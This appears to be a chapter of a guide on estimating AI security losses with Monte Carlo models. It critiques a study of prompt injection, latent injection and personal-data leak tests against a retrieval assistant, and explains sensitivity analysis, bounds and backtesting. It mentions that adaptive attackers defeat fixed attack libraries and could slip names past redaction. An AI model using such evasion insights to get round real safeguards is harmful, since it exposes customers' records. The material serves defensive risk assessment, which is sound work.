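| Attack | Tests | No safeguard | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 (98.1%) | 0 (1.9%) | 0 (1.9%) | 50 (98.1%) |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 (99.4%) | 18 (11.7%) | 160 (99.4%) | 160 (99.4%) |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 (99.8%) | 0 (0.2%) | 500 (99.8%) | 500 (99.8%) |
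| Divergence | 180 | 138 (76.4%) | 146 (80.8%) | 138 (76.4%) | 143 (79.1%) |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 (7.4%) | 2 (11.1%) | 0 (3.7%) | 1 (7.4%) |

These counts are the study's measured inputs. Everything else that goes into the returns is assumed.

### From success rates to dollars

For each attack and each configuration, Moulton and colleagues made 10,000 runs. Each run simulates one attempt, with a triangular loss if it succeeds. The simulated expected losses were:

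| Attack | Minimum, mode and maximum loss | No safeguard | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Latent injection | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Divergence | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
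| Attack generation | $500, $5,000, $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |

Multiplication gives the exact value of each average, as it did for the assistant:

success rate × (minimum + mode + maximum) / 3

For personal data on the unprotected system, 50 successes in 50 tests give a success rate of 51/52, and the mean loss is $185,000. The product is about $181,400, compared with $181,223 in the simulation. Doing this for every cell gives the exact totals and returns:

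| Safeguard | Simulated loss | Exact loss | Published return | Exact return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | $313,645 | | |
| Access control | $18,966 | $19,200 | 9.83 | 9.81 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $134,458 | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Output filter | $312,256 | $313,746 | 0.05 | −0.003 |

All 20 simulated averages are within 1.5 standard errors of the exact ones, so the simulation did what it was supposed to do.

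The estimated losses also depend on how many tests the researchers ran. Access control stopped attacks on personal data in all 50 tests, but its estimated loss from them under Laplace's rule is still about $3,600, nearly a fifth of its total. With 500 tests and still no successful attacks, that loss would be about $370. In attack generation, redaction's apparent saving of about $1,300 comes from one fewer successful attack in 25 tests.

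### A return made of simulation error

The tests found no benefit from the output filter, although its return of 0.05 looks like a small one. In four of the five families, the same number of attacks succeeded with and without the filter. In the fifth, divergence, 143 succeeded with the filter and 138 without it. The formula therefore gives an expected loss $102 higher with the filter than for the unprotected system, and a return just below zero. Chance alone could easily produce five extra successes in 180 tests.

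The published return is positive because the filter's simulation happened to draw lower losses. Most of the supposed saving comes from personal data, where the simulated loss fell by $1,146 although the success rate was the same. The loss in a single run has a standard deviation of about $114,000, so an average over 10,000 runs has a standard error of about $1,140, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about $1,600. The standard error of the filter's overall return is about 0.06, which is larger than the return.

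Moulton and colleagues write that they used the same random seed in every scenario, but the random draws evidently diverged between configurations. If the draws had stayed the same, equal success rates would have produced equal losses, and the false saving on personal data would have been zero. Access control and redaction also have the same success rate for personal data, yet their simulated losses differ by $528.

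The result is also weak evidence about output filters in general. All 50 attacks on personal data got past the filter. Social security numbers are easy to recognise by their format, so the filter's policy file probably had no effective rule against them. The researchers suggest that tuning or a broader policy might help.

### How many attacks a year?

Moulton and colleagues describe the $313,712 as the expected loss "per attack scenario", but the $30,000 as an annualised cost. Dividing a saving per attack by a cost per year gives a meaningful return only if attackers attempt each of the five attacks exactly once a year. They never state this assumption. *From Measurement to Management*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, distinguishes between the loss from a single event and the loss per year, and warns readers to account for frequency because most events do not happen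 every year.

If attackers attempt f sets of attacks a year, where a set is one attempt of each kind, then

return on control = f × saving per set / annual cost

Nobody knows f, but the analyst can calculate the value at which the return is 1. This is the break-even attack frequency:

f = annual cost / saving per set

The break-even frequency for access control is $30,000 / $294,444, or about 0.1 sets a year, so access control pays for itself if attackers try each kind of attack about once in ten years. For redaction, the break-even frequency is 0.17, or about once in six years. The output filter has no break-even frequency because it saves nothing.

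A manager can judge whether attacks will come more or less often than once in ten years much more easily than estimate their exact frequency. They will almost certainly come more often for a chatbot open to the public, but may not for an internal tool with 20 trusted users. Even a safeguard that breaks even on average will often look like a waste, because if sets of attacks arrive independently at an average rate of 0.1 a year, about 90% of years contain no attack.

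The break-even frequency also depends on which attacks occur. If prompt injection were the only threat, access control would break even at 0.56 attempts a year, but redaction would never break even. If attackers only wanted personal data, both would break even at 0.17 attempts a year.

The formula overstates the return when attacks are frequent. With 20 sets a year, it gives an expected loss of $6.3 million and a return of 196 for access control. But the attackers would be stealing the same names and numbers repeatedly, and a second theft rarely costs as much as the first. A model for a frequently attacked system should draw the number of attacks at random and cap the total loss at the value of the records.

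### The loss ranges and their source

Moulton and colleagues write that they took the minimum, mode and maximum losses from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024*. That report gives average costs by country, industry and cause, such as phishing or stolen credentials, but no minimum, mode or maximum for any of the five attacks. Its figures are also much larger than the study's. The average breach cost $4.88 million, and the lowest national average, Brazil's, was $1.36 million. In the study, the largest possible loss from all five attacks together is $960,000.

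The gap is partly due to breach size. IBM left out very small breaches, and those it averaged involved between 2,100 and 113,000 records. At IBM's figure of $179 per stolen customer record, the study's range for personal data corresponds to leaks of about 28 to 2,800 records, and in about 93% of successful attacks the simulated loss is less than the cost of a 2,100-record breach. The ranges might be reasonable for small leaks, but IBM's report isn't evidence of this because it covers larger ones.

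But the test system held 100,000 records. If an attacker copied all of them, the loss at $179 each would be about $17.9 million, almost 100 times the study's mean. The right figure depends on how many records leak before somebody stops the attack, which the study did not model.

The ranges also look like judgements made in round numbers. In four of the five, the mode is exactly ten times the minimum, and in three, the maximum is exactly ten times the mode. An analyst who reuses them should label them as assumptions. The dollar figures in the survey behind them are also less reliable than they look. Participants estimated their costs by marking a point on a line, without submitting accounts, and IBM warns that margins of error cannot be applied to the results because the sample was not scientific.

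In IBM's newer 2026 survey, which also covers only full data breaches, the average for prompt injection is $5.89 million, still about 110 times the study's mean of $53,667.

The returns depend on these assumed losses. If every loss were a tenth as large, access control would return 0.98 at one set of attacks a year, so it would not quite pay for itself. If a leak of personal data cost $4.88 million on average and the other losses stayed the same, the returns would be about 160 for access control and 156 for redaction. A return of 9.83 is therefore a poor guide to what a real company would save.

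### Access control against redaction

The ranking of the two safeguards is much more stable. They did equally well against personal data leaks, so the cost of such a leak, which makes up 58% of the unprotected system's expected loss, cancels out of the comparison. Subtracting the success rates in the other four families shows that access control saves more whenever

0.877 × latent injection + 0.996 × prompt injection > 0.074 × attack generation + 0.044 × divergence

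where each name stands for the mean loss from a successful attack of that kind. With the study's losses, the left side is about $118,000 and the right side about $2,800. Redaction would come out ahead only if attack generation and divergence cost about 43 times as much, relative to the two kinds of injection, as the study assumes. Even the right side rests on small differences that could be due to chance, such as two successes instead of none in 25 tests.

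The assumption of equal costs is more fragile. Moulton and colleagues priced every safeguard at $30,000 so that differences in return would reflect only differences in protection. That is a fair way to compare protection, but a buyer pays actual prices. If redaction costs $30,000 and access control costs more than about $49,300, redaction has the higher return per dollar. Access control still leaves the company better off overall until it costs about $145,000, because it saves $115,000 more per set of attacks. A company that can buy only one should compare savings minus costs. Return per dollar is more useful for spreading a limited budget over many independent safeguards.

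The returns on these two safeguards can't be added, because both reduce personal data leaks. Adding 9.83 and 5.97 would imply a saving of about $474,000, which is more than the expected loss of $314,000. A company that already has access control would gain almost nothing from redaction, since access control has already stopped those leaks. A company that already has redaction would save about $115,000 by adding access control, a return of 3.8, if the two together work as well as access control alone. The study didn't test the combination, only each safeguard separately.

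### What the access control test measured

Real access control lets only some people see the documents. Moulton and colleagues modelled it by making the documents unavailable to everyone. Since the names and numbers were the only documents, the system had nothing left to look up. This is equivalent to disconnecting a company's assistant from its customer records.

This makes the safeguard look better in two ways. First, the calculation ignores the value of the lost service, so by the same measure switching the whole system off would be better still, because it would save the entire $314,000. If document lookup is worth more than about $264,000 a year to the company, removing it costs more than it saves at one set of attacks a year. Second, the test had no attacker with permission to see the documents, such as a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account. If access control gives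 no protection against such attackers and they make 10% of the attempts, its return falls from 9.8 to 8.8. It stays ahead of redaction until they make about 39% of the attempts.

The drop in successful prompt injections, from 500 to none, is harder to explain. Prompt injections arrive in the user's message, and removing a list of names should not make a model less likely to follow them. Moulton and colleagues attribute the improvement to access control acting before the model sees a request. But divergence attacks also arrive in the request, and they succeeded slightly more often than before. Latent injection raises a similar question. The document store contained only names and numbers, so the hidden instructions must have come with the test requests. One possible explanation is that the system repeated the attacker's text when it answered from documents, and the automatic scoring counted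 this as a success. If access control stops only personal data leaks, it saves about as much as redaction, and its lead disappears whatever the losses are. It would be sensible to read a sample of the answers that Garak scored as successes before relying on that lead.

The expected loss also depends on the model. Prompt injection succeeded in all 500 tests of the unprotected system, but in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent without safeguards. At that rate, the expected loss from a prompt injection would be about $17,000 instead of $53,600, so a safeguard could save at most about $17,000.

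Scripted attacks, by contrast, can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* describes tests in which systems that had resisted an entire library of fixed attacks failed within three to five generations of an algorithm that kept modifying the attacks. The zeros in the access control and redaction columns come from attackers who never adapted. Redaction is an obvious target, since an adaptive attacker might look for names or number formats that the software fails to recognise.

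Attackers can also bypass the prompt. In its 2026 survey, IBM found that the most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). None of the five test families covers these routes.

The same survey provides a rough outside check on the value of access control. According to IBM, 92% of the organisations that reported an attack on their AI lacked proper access controls for it. Among all the organisations surveyed, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data. If the two answers refer to the same controls, and a fifth of all organisations suffered an attack on AI, the attacks hit about 4% of those with access controls and 31% of those without. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of access control, because organisations tend to judge their controls more harshly after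 a breach, and those with access controls probably have better security in other ways. A company can measure the effect more directly by testing access control that still admits authorised users, and counting attacks by those users separately from attacks by everyone else.

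## Check how far the result depends on assumed inputs

A simulation's result depends on its assumed inputs, and thousands of runs can make that result look far more precise than the inputs justify. Suppose the customer-service assistant's 5% success rate came from 5 successes in 100 tests. At 95% confidence, that count is compatible with true rates from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the expected annual loss could be from $39,000 to $271,000. With 10,000 runs, the simulation error is less than $3,000 either way. An analyst who reports "$120,000 ± $3,000" describes the model's output accurately but misleads the company, because that range leaves out the uncertainty in the success rate.

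The analyst can find out which inputs widen the range of results and whether an error in them would change the decision. The checks take anywhere from minutes to years, and the slowest is comparing the estimates with what happened.

### Vary one input at a time

The analyst sets one input to the low end of its range and then to the high end, keeps the others at their usual values, and recalculates the loss each time. For the assistant, the attack frequency comes from eight confirmed injections in six months, and suppose that the average severity is an expert judgement:

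| Input | Value used | 95% range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack frequency | 20 a year | 9 to 39 | $52,000 to $236,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% | $39,000 to $271,000 |
| Average severity | $120,000 | $40,000 to $282,000 | $40,000 to $282,000 |

The values used should be averages. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026), a study of the cost of software downtime, describes a common shortcut that sets each input to its median or most likely value. The most likely value in the assistant's triangular severity distribution is $50,000, so using it would give an expected loss of $50,000 instead of $120,000.

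The analyst should vary the form of the model as well as its numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends trying plausible alternative models to see whether they change the middle or the tail of the result. For example, switching the assistant's severities from triangular to log-normal distributions raised its expected loss to $161,000.

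This check understates the total uncertainty because several inputs can be wrong at once. The expected loss is about $5,600 with all three inputs at the bottom of their ranges and about $1.25 million with all three at the top. If the errors are independent, those extremes are very unlikely and the realistic range is narrower.

The check can also miss an important input. Suppose attackers can reach the customer records through either of two plug-ins, and both routes always work. Closing only one route changes nothing, so each looks unimportant, even though closing both would stop every attack.

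Varying inputs one at a time is nevertheless popular. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted the methods used in papers from many fields. In business and management, seven of the 21 papers varied inputs one at a time and four used a global method, which varies them all together, although at least 18 of the models were nonlinear. In computer science, 21 papers used a global method and nine varied inputs one at a time.

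### Divide the variance among the inputs

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a global method. They divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The index of input x is

S = Var(E[L | x]) / Var(L)

where L is the expected annual loss for a given set of inputs, and E[L | x] is its average when x is known. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of x.

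L should be the expected loss, not the loss in a single simulated year, which also varies by chance. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) compares three protection systems in this way and treats calculating the sensitivity to chance as pointless. The number of attacks next year depends partly on chance, which further study cannot reduce.

When the loss is a product of independent inputs, a formula gives the indices. If c is an input's standard deviation divided by its mean, then

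S = c² / ((1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × (1 + c₃²) − 1)

For the assistant, c is about 0.35 for the frequency, 0.44 for the success rate and 0.53 for the average severity. The expected loss then has a standard deviation of about $102,000, which divides up as follows:

| Input | Share of variance on its own | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack frequency | 17% | 27% |
| Success rate | 26% | 38% |
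| Average severity | 40% | 53% |

The first column adds up to 83%. The remaining 17% comes from interactions, such as a high success rate doing more damage when attacks are frequent. Even an unlimited number of red-team tests would remove only 26% of the variance on average, so the company would learn more by studying its costs.

For models without such a formula, the computer estimates each input's share of the variance from pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair use the same value for that input and draw all the others separately. The correlation between the paired results is the share due to that input alone. If the two runs instead use the same values for every input except that one, one minus the correlation is the input's share including its interactions with other inputs.

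The indices depend on the ranges the analyst entered, so a range that is too narrow makes an input look unimportant. If the experts had put the average severity between $71,000 and $190,000, its own share would drop from 40% to 15%, the smallest of the three. The company would then focus on red-team tests, even though it had learned nothing more about its costs.

Narrow ranges can also distort the average. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks to study AI misuse, and in two of them the expected harm fell when attackers gained access to current AI tools. They attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that the tools would hinder skilled attackers. But those experts had also replaced wide, skewed ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 for a log-normal quantity lowers its mean by 31%, even if the median stays the same.

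The formula also assumes independent inputs. *Restraint-Induced Loss* models dependence between inputs with a Gaussian copula, which draws correlated values from normal distributions and converts each to a value from its input's distribution. If the assistant's three inputs are log-normal and each pair has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the expected loss rises from $120,000 to about $156,000 and its standard deviation roughly doubles. When an analyst suspects that inputs are dependent but has no data on how, EPA recommends trying a range of assumptions and reporting the results.

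### Separate ignorance from chance

The assistant's annual loss is uncertain partly because the company doesn't know the true average attack frequency, success rate or severity. More data would reduce that uncertainty, but the loss would still vary because some years bring more successful attacks than others. Drawing a new attack frequency for every simulated year gives reasonable odds for next year's loss, but the results don't separate these two sources of uncertainty.

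A two-level simulation keeps them apart:

1. Draw one value for each quantity that the company doesn't know, such as the true success rate.
2. Keep those values fixed and simulate 2,000 years, drawing the attacks, their outcomes and their costs at random.
3. Record the average loss, the share of years without a loss and any percentiles of interest.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 500 times and look at the spread of each recorded result.

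The single best estimate of the assistant's chance of a year without a loss was 37%. The two-level simulation gives a 90% range of about 12% to 73% for that chance, and about $25,000 to $310,000 for the expected loss. Each of the 500 repetitions also produces its own exceedance curve, so plotting them all gives a band instead of a line.

The variance of the annual loss is the sum of two parts:

Var(L) = Var(E[L | θ]) + E[Var(L | θ)]

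Here L is the loss in one year and θ stands for all the unknown inputs. The first part comes from not knowing θ and the second from chance. For the assistant, they correspond to standard deviations of about $102,000 and $154,000, so uncertainty about θ accounts for 30% of the variance of a single year's loss. Its share rises to about 81% for the average loss over ten years, because good and bad years partly cancel out but an error in the success rate affects every year.

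Step 2 needs enough simulated years, or the analyst will mistake random variation in the simulation for uncertainty about the inputs. Where a formula gives the expected loss, the analyst can use it instead of simulating years, as *Restraint-Induced Loss* does.

Murray and colleagues chose a single level to keep their method simple, so their simulation leaves out chance variation in actual damages. They hope to support claims such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but the simulation gives only the probability that expected annual damages are more than $Y. The two probabilities may be close for worldwide losses from thousands of attacks, if no single attack dominates the total, but they can be far apart for one company.

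The choice of method can change an estimate substantially even when the data stay the same. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four methods to data from one contaminated site in the United States: an ordinary simulation, a pair of two-level simulations with different uncertain inputs, and a simulation of individual exposures. The estimates of high-end health risk ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 16. The simulation of individual exposures gave the lowest estimate, so this factor overstates the effect of adding a second level.

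### Use bounds where no distribution is justified

A two-level simulation still needs a distribution for every unknown input. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) argues that choosing these distributions often requires unjustified assumptions. For example, nobody measured the shape of the distribution for the assistant's average severity.

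Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, starts by multiplying two quantities. One lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. In an attack model, they could be the chances of passing two steps of an attack. The product must lie between 0.06 and 0.20, and the information supports no stronger conclusion.

When Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, almost a third of the 55 who replied wanted to use probabilities, mostly by simulating both quantities as uniform distributions. This concentrates the results in the middle, although both quantities might really be at the top of their ranges. The simulation gives only an 11% chance that the product is above 0.16, and that figure comes entirely from the choice of uniform distributions.

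Not knowing how the inputs depend on each other causes the same problem. If an attack passes one step with probability p and another with probability q, the chance that it passes both is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. If p is 60% and q is 70%, the attack succeeds between 30% and 60% of the time, while assuming independence gives 42%. In Ferson's example with two log-normal quantities, a simulation that assumes independence gives a 6.5% chance that their product exceeds a limit, but the true chance could be anything from zero to 25%. Trying every possible correlation would not reveal the whole range, because correlation describes only one kind of dependence.

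Probability bounds analysis extends this to whole distributions. It produces an upper and a lower exceedance curve, and the true curve lies between them if the information entered is correct. For the assistant's expected loss, multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a lower bound of $5,600, and multiplying the high ends gives an upper bound of $1.25 million. Each range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the bounds hold with at least 85% confidence, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however the errors are related.

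The company can still make some decisions with bounds this wide. Within them, a filter that blocks 20% of successful injections saves between about $1,100 and $250,000 a year. The filter is therefore worth buying if it costs $1,000 a year, but not if it costs $300,000. If it costs $10,000, the company can't tell from these bounds whether to buy it, so it has to get better data or rely on its judgement.

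Ferson's argument depends on treating probability as the frequency of events. He admits that most theorists now treat it as a person's degree of belief instead. On their view, an analyst who considers every value in a range equally likely may use a uniform distribution. Ferson answers that an analyst's beliefs have no place in decisions about public health. His point is strongest when the people who bear the risk, such as customers whose records could leak, didn't choose the analyst. A company spending its own money can reasonably act on its own beliefs, as long as it doesn't mistake them for data.

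Ferson's title is also slightly overstated, because he lists two-level Monte Carlo simulation among the methods that can handle uncertain input distributions. But this method can't guarantee that the true answer lies inside the range it produces.

### Find the input value that would reverse the decision

The break-even calculation that gave an attack frequency for the safeguard study works for any input. Suppose that the filter costs $10,000 a year. It saves 20% of the expected loss, so it pays for itself if the expected loss is above $50,000. The analyst can convert that threshold into a break-even value for each input, with the others unchanged:

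| Input | Value used | Break-even value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack frequency | 20 a year | 8.3 a year | 9 to 39 |
| Success rate | 5% | 2.1% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Average severity | $120,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 to $282,000 |

An error in the frequency alone is unlikely to reverse the decision, but an error in either of the other two inputs could. To break even, the filter must also block at least 8.3% of the injections that would otherwise succeed, and the company can test whether it does before buying it.

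The two-level simulation combines these possibilities. The expected loss is below $50,000 in about 22% of its draws, so the filter has about a 22% chance of not being worth its price. The company should still buy it if it wants the highest average return, because the average saving is $24,000.

Further research would do little to improve this decision. If the company could learn the true expected loss for free before buying, it would skip the purchase in those 22% of cases and save only about $700 a year on average. Murray and colleagues suggest putting effort into the experiments with the highest value of information, so an expensive new round of tests isn't justified for this purchase. The same tests could be well worth the money for a safeguard that costs $25,000 and saves about as much.

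### Compare past estimates with what happened

None of these checks shows whether the model's estimates match real events. To find that out, the company has to keep its estimates and compare them with what later happens, which is known as backtesting.

Some parts of an estimate are much easier to test than others. The assistant's model predicts 20 attempts a year, and the filter should catch 80% of them, or 16. If staff confirm 30 caught attempts in a year, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a Poisson-distributed count with a mean of 16 reaches 30 in only about 0.1% of years. The annual loss is a much weaker test, because a year without a loss has a probability of 37% if the model's success rate is right and 14% if the true rate is twice as high.

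The tail of the loss distribution is even harder to check. If the model is right, there is a 60% chance that annual losses will stay below its 95th percentile for ten years in a row. If losses above that level are really twice as common as the model predicts, the chance is still 35%. A single company will rarely have enough years of data to distinguish the two cases, so it needs data from other companies.

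The company can learn faster from many small predictions. Suppose its analysts gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as monthly attempts or the cost of an incident, and only 12 of the true values fell inside. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors were independent, the chance of 12 or fewer falling inside would be less than one in 2,000. The analysts should therefore widen their ranges before the next estimate.

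If a company buys a safeguard because of a high loss estimate, a low loss afterwards doesn't prove the estimate was wrong. The analyst should therefore record one forecast with the safeguard and one without it, then compare the actual loss with the forecast that matches what the company did.

Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, before anyone knows the results. One of their models also predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models can solve all the tasks in BountyBench. They expect the rise to be big enough for threat intelligence firms to notice. But AI models and attacks are both changing quickly, so it is difficult to tell whether AI caused a rise in attacks.

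### How much measurement changes an estimate

The best evidence on replacing assumed inputs with measured ones comes from conventional networks. Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, start with a simulation that converts vulnerability scores into probabilities:

probability = (score / 10)^κ

Nothing determines the right value of κ, but a score of 7.2 becomes 72% when κ is 1 and 52% when κ is 2. The Host Active Verification Engine runs harmless versions of known attacks against the machine or a copy of it and counts how many succeed. It then combines the measured success rate with the score, giving more weight to the measurement when its confidence interval is narrow.

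They simulated an attacker moving through a network of five machines towards an industrial control screen. The table gives the chance that the attacker reaches it:

| κ | From scores alone | With measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 89.1% |
| 1.5 | 23.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 83.1% |

The arbitrary choice of κ changes the first estimate by a factor of 4.6 but the second by a factor of only 1.12. The second changes less because the measured rates carry at least 82% of the weight in every step. κ would have little influence even if those rates were wrong, so this stability doesn't show that the second estimate is accurate.

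These estimates could well be too low. Sammartino and Pasquini call them lower bounds because a different attack on the same weakness might work where the tested one failed. Repeating the same attack doesn't fix this, which is also true of red-team tests.

The size of the correction depends on the invented network. With κ at 1, measurement raises the estimate by 124%. Much of that increase comes from the last step, where the score-based probability was 45% because the analyst had given partial credit for protections on that machine. Another machine with the same kind of flaw got no such credit, and its score-based probability was 72%. If the last step had also started at 72%, the estimate would have risen by about 45% instead of 124%.

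The tests of real software are more convincing. One flaw in a widely used program has a score of 7.8. Attacks on it succeeded in all 50 trials with the protections switched off and in none of 100 trials with the default settings. No rule for converting scores to probabilities could have been right in both cases, because the score was the same. Another flaw, in a web server, was exploitable in every trial whatever the protections.

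*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared a simulator calibrated on earlier literature with one real language model. The correlations between simulated and measured attack success were only 0.22 to 0.47. An analyst who applies an older success rate to a newer model should therefore label that rate as an assumption.

### Why invented scenarios don't validate a framework

If an analyst assumes that a filter blocks 20% of otherwise successful attacks, the simulated expected loss will be 20% lower with the filter, even if the real filter blocks nothing. Yet many publications introduce a framework, run it on a made-up scenario, and present the results as evidence that it works.

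Such a run can confirm that the program works as intended, as it did in the safeguard study. It can also show what follows from a set of assumptions, which is useful when the consequences are hard to foresee. To validate the model, researchers need an outcome they didn't use to build it, such as next year's incident count or the result of a new red-team exercise. The simulation of AI governance in healthcare compared its options only in simulated hospitals, so no number of runs could have shown which works best in a real one.

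### Rough numbers against verbal ratings

Critics of quantitative estimates say that an invented number is worse than an honest rating of "high", because people trust numbers more than they should. EPA partly agrees, warning that readers may mistake a distribution based on expert judgement for one based on hard data unless the analyst labels it clearly.

Hubbard and other advocates of quantification reply that a verbal rating rests on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Two managers can agree that a risk is "high" while one has in mind a loss every year and the other a loss every twenty years. Giving numbers would reveal the disagreement. Numerical predictions can also be checked against later events and corrected. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If recorded damage stays flat, the model needs review, whereas a prediction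 that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

The advocates have the better argument about words, but their case depends on someone later comparing the numbers with what happened. Otherwise, a number has the authority of a measurement but is never corrected. Murray and colleagues, who support the method, publish detailed figures in their study of AI misuse so that experts can find exactly where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

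A sensible compromise is to report rough numbers, rounded and with a range. "About $120,000 a year, and plausibly anywhere from $25,000 to $310,000" is far more useful to a manager than "high", and readers won't mistake it for a precise figure.

### When shared errors cancel

An error that multiplies every option's saving by the same factor changes the amounts but not their order. Suppose the company is choosing between the filter that blocks 20% of successful injections, which saves $24,000 a year, and a stronger one that blocks 30% and saves $36,000. If the true attack frequency is half the estimate, the savings fall to $12,000 and $18,000, but the stronger filter still saves 50% more.

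An error in the assumed attack frequency can change the decision because it changes how much each filter saves but not its price. If the stronger filter costs $20,000 and the weaker one $10,000, an extra $12,000 in savings justifies the extra $10,000 in price. At half the attack frequency, the stronger filter saves only $6,000 more, so the weaker one is the better purchase.

The analyst can measure how often the better option on average is the worse choice by testing both options with the same draws of the unknown inputs, as *Restraint-Induced Loss* does for every strategy it compares. In the assistant's two-level simulation, the stronger filter is better by $2,000 a year on average but is the worse choice in about 55% of the draws. Its average advantage comes from a minority of draws with very high losses.

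Errors also fail to cancel when they affect the options differently. Suppose the company compares the weaker filter, which saves $24,000 a year, with the earlier insurance policy for losses above $300,000, which pays out about $12,000 a year on average. If every attack costs twice as much as assumed, the filter's saving doubles to $48,000, but the average payout rises about sevenfold, to roughly $86,000. The policy is then worth more than the filter, even though both estimates understated attack costs by the same factor.

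The same applies to inputs that only one option uses. If testers tested the filter only against known attacks, its estimated saving may be too high, but the estimated value of the insurance policy is unaffected.

### What to disclose

EPA's conditions for accepting a Monte Carlo analysis include enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For a threat estimate, the analyst should disclose:

- the scenario, the period, and any threats or costs left out;
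- the model's formulas, the software, the run count and the random seed;
- every input's value, range and source, labelled as measured or assumed;
- whether each range describes chance, ignorance or both;
- which inputs the model treats as independent, and how the result changes if they are not;
- the simulation error and, separately, the range that comes from uncertain inputs;
- the inputs that matter most, and the values at which the decision would change;
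- how earlier estimates compared with what happened, or that nobody has checked.
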